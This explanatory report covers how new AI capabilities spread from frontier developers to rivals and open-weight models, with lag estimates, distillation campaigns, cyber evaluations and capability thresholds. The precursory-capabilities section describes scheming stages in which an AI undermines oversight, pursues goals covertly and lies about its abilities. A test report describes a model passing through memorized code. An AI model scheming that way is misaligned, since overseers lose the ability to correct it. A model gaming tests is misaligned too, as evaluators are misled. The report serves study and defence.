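# Detecting new AI capabilities before they spread from the leading developers to others

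## How new capabilities start in a few laboratories and spread

An AI capability is a kind of task that a model can carry out, such as proving a theorem, writing a working program or finding a security flaw in one. New capabilities usually appear first at one or two frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and often in models that the public cannot yet use. Other developers catch up some months later, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, eventually do too. Researchers call this spread from the first developer to everyone else diffusion.

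For most capabilities, the delay before other developers catch up matters mainly to competitors, but for a few it matters to everyone. A model that can break into computer networks is less dangerous while one company controls who may use it. During that time, software makers can repair the flaws it would exploit, provided somebody has noticed what the model can do. How long they have depends on how the capability spreads.

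### Why the largest spenders usually come first

Training a large model means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and developers who can pay for more of this computation ("compute") generally get better models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned that observation into a small formal model. A developer spends *i* dollars. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and training algorithms convert the operations into performance:

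$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Performance, meaning something directly measurable such as a language model's error in predicting the next word, tends to improve smoothly. But a capability, meaning something the model can do in the world, may appear rather abruptly once performance passes some level.

Both functions improve over time because chips get cheaper per operation and researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. As the cost of reaching a given performance falls, more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance each year, for the leader as much as for anyone else (the performance effect).

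Suppose, more cautiously, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves only once a year, and that some capability needs a level that costs $100 million today. Suppose also that a leader spends $100 million on its largest training run every year, and a follower spends $12.5 million.

| Year | Cost of the fixed level | Leader's run, at year-0 prices | Follower's run, at year-0 prices |
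|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $12.5 million |
| 1 | $50 million | $200 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $400 million | $50 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | $800 million | $100 million |

The follower gets the capability in year 3. In general, an actor with budget *B* waits log₂(*C*/*B*) years, where *C* is the initial cost, so a research group with $100,000 waits about ten years. But by year 3 the leader is training models that would have cost $800 million at the start, and whatever it discovers with them will not reach the follower until year 6. If budgets stay flat, the gap never closes, and each actor gets new capabilities a fixed number of years after the leader.

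Budgets change over time. If the leader doubles its spending every year and the follower does not, the delay grows. The follower then reaches the leader's year 1 level in year 5, four years later instead of three. If both double their spending every year, the delay shrinks to eighteen months because the follower advances further each year.

The developers with the most money do not always have an advantage. Where extra performance stops being useful, as it did long ago in reading handwritten digits, followers catch up completely. Some specialised models also need little compute. Training AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the operations used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3, according to Pilz and colleagues. Monitoring only the largest training runs could therefore miss a dangerous biological tool.

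*China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, yet finds the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. If budgets were flat and the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a sixteenfold gap would mean a lag of four years, or about two at the image classifier's pace. Rising budgets on both sides explain part of the difference, and national chip totals are a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Still, the followers probably owe a good deal of their progress to something other than their own chips.

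### How a capability gets out

A rival can develop the same capability independently, helped by knowing that it is possible. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reported that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, and a similarly capable open counterpart, OpenFold, followed two years later. Announcement dates can make this gap look longer than it was. DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model that outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, in December 2021, nineteen months after GPT-3. Gopher's documentation suggests that DeepMind had developed it by December 2020, only seven months after GPT-3.

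Published methods make such work much easier, but the leading developers have largely stopped publishing them. OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that improvements in training efficiency now spread mainly when employees change companies and take their knowledge with them. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that improvements can spread before any release, in a way that outsiders can hardly track.

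Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest form, an operator sends the teacher many prompts on the skill in question and trains the student to give similar answers. Answers that include the intermediate reasoning are especially valuable, since the student can also learn how to reach the answer. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, or write practice problems on which the student trains by trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used the method on another company's model, spending less than $600 to train a model called Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

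Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique on a much larger scale. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, copying can start within about a day of a model's release. However, the attribution is based on Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, as IBTimes UK reported in *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

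How much a student model gains from distillation is less clear than the scale of the campaigns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the gain depends partly on how many outputs the operator can obtain and how much compute is available to train the student. Distillation narrows a compute gap, but a Reuters review, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, concluded that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

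Hiding the teacher model's reasoning makes its abilities somewhat harder to copy. OpenAI compared two copies of one student model, trained on coding and defensive security tasks. One received the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other received only the summaries that ordinary users see. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it kept its lead only at the largest computing budget tested. The greater security concern may be that, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, the student can pick up the teacher's skills without its safeguards, and may then help with a cyberattack that the teacher would have refused.

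An intruder who steals a model's parameters gets everything the model can do, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that this can happen before deployment. Parameters can also leak without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in violation of the terms.

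Lastly, a developer may publish a model's parameters on purpose. The conference version of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) treats this as immediate and irreversible diffusion. The developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded, even if it removes the download link.

### From o1 to R1

The spread of reasoning models involved several of these channels. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a language model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. The company reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. OpenAI kept that model internal for the time being and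 released an early version, o1-preview, which ranked only in the 62nd percentile, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on the reasoning.

Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with its parameters and a description of the method. The paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starts from an experimental model called R1-Zero, which the company trained without any human-written examples of reasoning. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. Simple rules scored each attempt for a correct final answer and the right format, and the procedure then compared each score with the rest of its group:

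$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI's o1 had scored 74% on the same exam. Each company tested its own model, perhaps under different conditions, so the four-point difference is weak evidence that R1-Zero was better. But DeepSeek had clearly reached about the same level as o1, which OpenAI had held back in September.

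Whether this was independent re-creation is in dispute. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek had distilled American models since at least 2024 to train both R1 and V3, the model family on which R1 builds. According to Just Security, OpenAI had earlier told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. The allegation and the paper can both be true, because reinforcement learning may account for the climb from 15.6% to 77.9% even if the starting model had already learned from some of OpenAI's outputs. The dispute hardly mattered to those who wanted to use or build on R1, because DeepSeek had published the training method and the parameters, along with several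 smaller distilled models of its own.

The full interval was also longer than four months, because OpenAI must have had o1 before announcing it in September. A defender who began preparing only then had already lost some of the available time.

### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time between detecting a capability and its wide availability, in which defenders can act. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar "critical period", which runs from the first discovery of a dangerous capability to its spread to malicious actors. The starting point matters, because a capability can exist for a good while before anyone finds it. If the diffusion lag is the time from the first model with the capability to the first open-weight model with it, and the monitoring lag is the delay before tests reveal it in the first model, then:

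preparation window = diffusion lag − monitoring lag

If a capability takes eight months to spread from the leading developers to others, and testing for it takes three months, defenders have five months to prepare. If testing takes nine months, defenders have no time to prepare, and they learn of the capability when somebody uses it.

A capability typically passes through five stages before the window closes, and more ways out open as it goes.

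| Stage | Who can use the model | What can carry the capability further |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance in training | The team running the training | Staff moves, theft |
| Internal use | Employees of the developer | The same, with more people involved |
| Limited release | Chosen testers and customers | Distillation by those with access; leaks, if they hold the parameters; re-creation, once rivals hear of it |
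| Public release | Anyone with an account | Distillation on a large scale |
| Open-weight equivalent | Anyone with suitable hardware | Unrestricted copying and modification |

The stages can differ in length, and some models skip one. LLaMA went from limited release to the open internet in a week, whereas Gopher apparently stayed inside DeepMind for a year. Performance can also jump unexpectedly during training. R1-Zero's did at step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers, and only people watching the run could have seen it.

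A capability found in the first two stages gives defenders the most time, but four things make it hard to see there:

- The model is unreleased, so outsiders cannot test it and depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.
- The tests are too coarse, and a test that counts only complete success can show zero until a model suddenly passes.
- The testers did not push the model to its best, so an ability stayed hidden that better prompts, more tools or a longer working time would have brought out.
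- Nobody was testing for that ability, since a general-purpose model could be good at far more tasks than anyone can check.

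## Measuring how long the leaders stay ahead

The diffusion lag determines how fast detection has to be, and anyone can estimate that lag from public scores and release dates. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months. They are based on different skills and tests, and sometimes on different starting dates, so a defender needs to know which estimate applies to the capability in question.

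### Subtracting one date from another

The calculation requires a measure on which both open-weight and closed models have scores. A closed model is one that people can use only through a service the developer controls. The gap is the open-weight model's release date minus the release date of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lead of closed models over open-weight ones on 3 December 2026, using the Progress Index. The index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach that level.

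| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 |
| 23 October | Moonshot offers K3.1 Pro through its own service | 52 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the parameters | 64 |
| 3 December | Raschka makes his comparison | 93 |

Raschka gives two correct figures, 64 and 93 days. The diffusion lag, the time the capability took to get from a closed model to one that anyone could download, was 64 days. The 93 days run from when a model first reached the best open-weight model's level to the day he looked. This second figure grows by one each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) confused the two, presenting 93 days as the time Moonshot needed to catch up.

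The average lag also depends on whether it is measured only on release days or over the whole period. Suppose a better open-weight model appears every three months, and each is two months behind the leaders on the day it comes out. The average is two months if only release days are counted, but three and a half months if every day is counted, because the lag grows from two months to five before the next release.

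Raschka notes that neither of his figures counts the time a model existed privately. As with o1, the full interval was longer, and testers inside Anthropic could have used the extra time. Moonshot must also have had K3.1 Pro before 23 October, which matters to anyone worried about Moonshot itself but doesn't change when criminals could download the model.

This kind of lag can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had matched it, so its lag was still unknown. Defenders care most about this case, and they can only assume that it will resemble earlier ones. Averaging over only the recent closed models that have already been matched would underestimate the lag, because it would leave out the slowest cases.

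The lag varied a lot in those earlier cases. On the same index, Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. (R1's 130 days are the four months since o1-preview.) Someone who had planned around Llama's 71 days would have had more time than expected before R1, and someone who had planned around R1's 130 days would have had less than expected before K3.1 Pro.

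### American and Chinese developers

The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is also roughly the lag between the two countries. In December, the leading American open-weight model was Ergo, which scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 177 days earlier. American open-weight models were therefore about three months behind Chinese ones.

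Chinese developers tend to announce a model, and often sell access to it, shortly before they publish the parameters. The interval was 12 days for K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government AI testing institutes, gives a planned interval of 11 days for Kimi K3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold the parameters back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. So the Chinese developers themselves are a week or two closer to the American frontier than the open-weight lag suggests.

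This could change. In November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing might delay the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot, perhaps pushing Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

### How far to trust a single lag

A small error in a model's score can become a large error in its estimated lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its table gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, an ECI of 148.2. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, which gives K2.5 a lag of 173 days. But Epoch's confidence interval for K2.5 runs from 145.1 to 154.6. At the low end, OpenAI's o3 had already reached K2.5's score in April 2025, and the lag would be more than nine months. At the high end, K2.5 would have been ahead of every closed model in the table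 at the time. This range overstates the uncertainty in the lag, since errors in the index probably move many models' scores in the same direction. Still, the lag for one model could easily be off by a month or two.

Gaps in points are even harder to interpret, because the same gain can take different amounts of time. When Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, announced in July 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to 3%, it did not indicate how long closing the gap would take. According to Epoch's table, OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but less than four months to gain eight points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

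Scores on an index can also change because its tests change. In October, kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on Artificial Analysis's other index, the Intelligence Index, three behind the leader. By December, EconoTimes reported a score of 46 or 47, 11 to 12 points behind. Artificial Analysis revises the tests in that index from one version to the next, which presumably explains the lower score and is why Raschka used the Progress Index instead.

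Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks should be used for models of all periods, because each benchmark belongs to its own era. The objection is reasonable. Leader and follower both get nearly everything right on an old test, so the gap between them seems to vanish, and both may score close to zero on a very new one. An index that links many tests of different difficulty, like the ECI, partly solves this problem.

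### The published estimates

Epoch has the longest-running series of estimates for general ability. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the estimate for the period since January 2026 and found a slightly larger lag.

Mozilla instead used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted one trend to the open-weight models and another to the closed ones, then measured the gap between them in months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla advocates for open models, and its technology chief has described the report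 as partly advocacy. However, the report's result agrees with Epoch's, so there is no particular reason to distrust it.

A third approach, used in a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, was to measure the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same threshold. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart. This produced about 110 lags, which the analysts split by whether the test questions were public.

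Two estimates cover only cyberattack skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ran open-weight and closed models through the same tests and looked for the closed model that performed most like each open-weight one. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI that Epoch built for cyber skills.

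| Estimate | Skill measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General (ECI) | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware on Mozilla's fit, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, tests through most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
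| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Public tests flatter the followers

The largest disagreement in the table is within a single analysis, where the same method gave a lag nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train, deliberately or accidentally, on questions copied from the public tests or similar to them. Their models then score higher on those tests than their general ability justifies, and seem to catch up sooner.

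Memorization can help a model pass a test. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed, even without internet access. But Irregular had seen closed models do this as well, so memorization inflates the scores of both open and closed models and does not by itself shrink the lag between them.

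There are also reasons to think the private figure is too high. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test meant to be private, and this could have raised the closed models' scores. The private tests in the sample also lean towards reasoning problems, where open-weight models may be weaker.

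One test from November 2026 points the other way. The Israeli firm A Security generated new web applications with 14 planted vulnerabilities each, so that no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find each vulnerability at least once in three runs. The test was small, included no Anthropic models, and ran inside A Security's own four-agent system, which gave each model 100 leads to follow up. It therefore doesn't show that open-weight models had caught up with the frontier, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that their cyber skills are mostly memorised answers.

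Private tests probably give a closer estimate of the lag for real work, though their figure of eight to ten months is probably too high.

### One model can have several lags

An average over many skills hides large differences between them, as it does for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Mozilla charted the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the same look-back method as Raschka to place it on the Intelligence Index, and AISI tested its cyber skills in two ways.

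| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (within a point) | 2 months |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The lag is longer on tests of long attacks than on tests of coding. Followers seem to have concentrated on coding. Doubleword's *Prediction*, an AI company's analysis of 18 tests, found that open-weight models had cut their lag on coding from 15 months to one or two, while the gap had grown somewhat on most of the other tests. Lags can be long outside coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

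Rankings can even reverse depending on which skills are tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, has a higher ECI than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released that May. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found K2 Thinking weaker than Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks that require many steps. On those skills, K2 Thinking was therefore more than five and a half months behind, which no one could have inferred from the ECI scores.

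A developer can also hold back one skill. Moonshot removed the cybersecurity material from the training of the downloadable version of K3.1 Pro. On an internal test with recently discovered flaws, the full version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the stripped version 81.0%, according to kv.by. The 64 days therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of the lag in cybersecurity, although 81.0% is still well above the 33.3% that Kimi K3 scored a few months earlier.

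### Who can run the model

All of these estimates count a model as available once its parameters are online. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running the model lists 64 or more specialised chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's report describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have it. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

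So defenders may have up to a year if they are worried about people working alone on home computers, but they should not count on that long against criminal groups, which can rent the hardware. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either Claude model. At these prices, an attacker can afford to use a somewhat weaker model and retry when it fails.

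### From months to ability

How much worse is a model that is four months behind? If time horizons double every *D* months and the follower is *L* months late, then

$$\frac{\text{follower's horizon}}{\text{leader's horizon}} = 2^{-L/D}$$

If the follower is four months behind and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the follower handles tasks half as long as the leader's. With the same doubling time and a leader that completes tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the follower's task lengths at other lags are as follows.

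| Lag | Follower's share of the leader's horizon | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 5.7 hours |
| 4 months | 50% | 4 hours |
| 6.5 months | 32% | 2.6 hours |
| 9 months | 21% | 1.7 hours |

The same lag means a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of closed models doubles more slowly, every 5.5 months, so the 4.4-month lag leaves open-weight models at 57% of the leaders' horizon. Mozilla put the horizon of closed models at 8 to 12 hours, which would put that of open-weight models at about 4.6 to 6.9 hours.

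Mozilla also reports that open-weight models are doubling faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. It would be unwise to plan on this. Doubleword extended a trend line to predict that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best one to be 93 days behind. The average lag across Doubleword's own 18 tests had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

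### The window for cyber skills in 2026

For cyberattack skills, the best estimate of the diffusion lag in 2026 is four to seven months from the public release of a closed model. The short end comes from AISI's 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, from novice to expert. The long end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which requires a model to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer such simulations than short tasks, and because it could not tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, from a different set of tests, also supports the long end.

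The lag could be shorter than this. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Followers can also improve quickly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, about ten weeks after its predecessor. The company reports in *GLM-5.3* that further training alone more than doubled scores on tests of exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack), and that cyber skills grew faster than it expected.

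The lag was probably longer for the most dangerous skills. In July 2026, the joint British and American test evaluated Kimi K3 on 41 exploitation tasks. The Decoder reports that K3 averaged 32.2%, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target system in 20 of the tasks, and K3 in none. A month later, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. Irregular compared this to a progression it had seen in closed models that began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Counting from GPT-5.2 gives a lag of more than eight months.

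The answer also depends on what counts as having the capability. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Judged by its average run, it was well short of the capability, but an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed.

The sharpest test of the window came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber skill that AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat these gains. At the usual lag, they would have done so between August and November. In mid-October, Barry still ranked GLM-5.3, released in August, as the top open-weight model, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. If he counted back from August, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from January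 or February, and open-weight models had still not matched the April gains after nearly six months. If he counted back from October, it matched closed models from between mid-March and mid-April, and may have only just caught up with the first of the new models after about four months.

Defenders were in trouble before other developers had fully caught up with the leaders, however. By the end of October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, for about $1,000 each.

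A defender planning for the next jump in capabilities should probably assume a lead of four months, because underestimating the lead does less harm than overestimating it. If testers then need three months after a model's release to establish what it can do, defenders have one month left for repairs. Testers can gain time by working faster or by starting before the release, but either way they must already know which skills to test for.

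## Deciding what to look for and which tests to use

Testers start from a particular harm because they can't check a model for danger in general. They work out what abilities someone would need to cause that harm, which of those abilities are scarce today, and whether a model could supply them. Developers call this threat modelling and usually do it with specialists in the field, such as virologists or network engineers.

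Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down the computer networks of many hospitals at once. It needs a way into each network, a route from the first machine it controls to the ones the hospital depends on, and enough skilled people to do this in many places at the same time. A model that could do the work of skilled intruders, who are scarce, would help the gang far more than one that writes slightly better fraudulent emails, since gangs can already write convincing ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls an obstacle like this shortage of skilled people a "bottleneck", and says the aim of testing is to find out whether a model removes it.

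Testers can pick the wrong bottleneck. For example, the Forum says a model that is bad at inventing new biological threats might still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. Attackers can also combine a model that has good ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, when neither would get past the bottleneck alone.

### Precursory capabilities

If testers wait until a model can do the intruder's whole job, the capability may already be spreading to other developers. A precursory capability is a lesser ability that comes before the dangerous one and gives earlier warning. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, a paper from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2024) define it strictly as a simpler skill that the dangerous action requires. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace how one event leads to the next.

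Their example is a thief who wants to empty a bank vault. The thief needs to be a locksmith, which requires handling tools, which in turn requires being able to see or feel them. Under this definition, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. A thief who can't open any lock can't rob the vault, but one who can open locks may still fail. Some indispensable skills, such as good hand-eye coordination, are also too common to be a useful warning, since surgeons and many others need them too.

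In their zoning taxonomy, Pistillo and Stix arrange precursory capabilities in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the first zones, the system can reason about itself and recognize that others can affect it. Later it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight, and after that it can pursue goals covertly or lie about its abilities. In the last zones, it can do so undetected under strong oversight.

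For the attack on hospitals, the zones might look like this:

| Zone | Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains what unfamiliar code does | Written questions |
| 2 | Finds a security flaw in a program | Programs with planted flaws |
| 3 | Turns a flaw into a working attack | An isolated target machine |
| 4 | Links many steps into an attack on a network | A cyber range (a simulated network) |
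| Red line | Attacks many well-defended real networks without human help | None that is safe and legal to run in full |

Real models don't always reach the zones in this order. Kimi K3 once completed an entire simulated network attack, yet never gained full control of the target in its exploitation tasks, presumably because the simulated network had easier ways in. So a model doesn't strictly need to reach zone 3 before zone 4. Pistillo and Stix suggest drawing the abilities as a network rather than a single line, which would allow for several routes. But if there is another route, a model that fails one precursor test may still have the dangerous capability, so testers have to watch each route they know of.

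Developers already use parts of this approach. Anthropic, for example, has listed exploiting software flaws and accumulating resources among the simpler precursors of dangerous autonomy. Pistillo and Stix want all developers to agree on one much fuller list, and to tell government testing institutes as soon as a model shows one of the abilities on it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that each ability could trigger a safety commitment of its own. A shared list would make warnings from different companies comparable, but defenders also need to know how many months separate one zone from the next, which the list alone would not show.

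### Setting thresholds

A capability threshold sets in advance how much ability is enough to require action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach, uses five criteria to decide which capabilities get a threshold. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that existing tools could not have caused it at that scale or cost, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

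OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each capability it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting important flaws automatically. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

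These thresholds describe what a model could do, but a test produces a score, so somebody has to decide which score corresponds to the threshold. One option is to compare the model with human experts. If a novice using the model still does much worse than people with doctorates in the subject, testers can conclude that the bottleneck remains. They can also check which scores went along with success in more realistic trials, or ask specialists which score to use and add a safety margin. The comparison with experts assumes that anything well below expert level is harmless, which is doubtful for cyberattacks because a mediocre attacker can keep trying.

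The decision may come before anyone has shown that a model meets the definition. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, after a few days of internal results. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Acting before there is proof is the right approach for early warning, because no test could quickly establish that a model can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", and waiting would use up the time that the threshold was supposed to provide.

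### Four kinds of test

The tests that resemble the feared outcome most closely are also the slowest and most expensive.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and reasoning | Whether anyone could act on the answers | Cheap; results within days |
| Automated task | Whether the model can do one piece of work, such as repairing a program | How the pieces fit together | Fairly cheap; results within days |
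| Simulated environment | Whether the model can link many steps | Live defenders and other real obstacles | Expensive to build, much quicker to reuse |
| Trial with human participants | How much the model helps people | Obstacles that the organisers remove, such as getting a laboratory | Very expensive; takes months |

Before a model can answer questions usefully, its developer can measure how well it predicts the next word in, say, biology papers. Unusually good predictions are an early hint that it is learning the subject well. The Frontier Model Forum says comparisons based on automated tests take a few days, while a closer look at particular bottlenecks takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if it finds something. It suggests running human trials only periodically, to assess the general state of the technology, because testing every new model this way may be infeasible.

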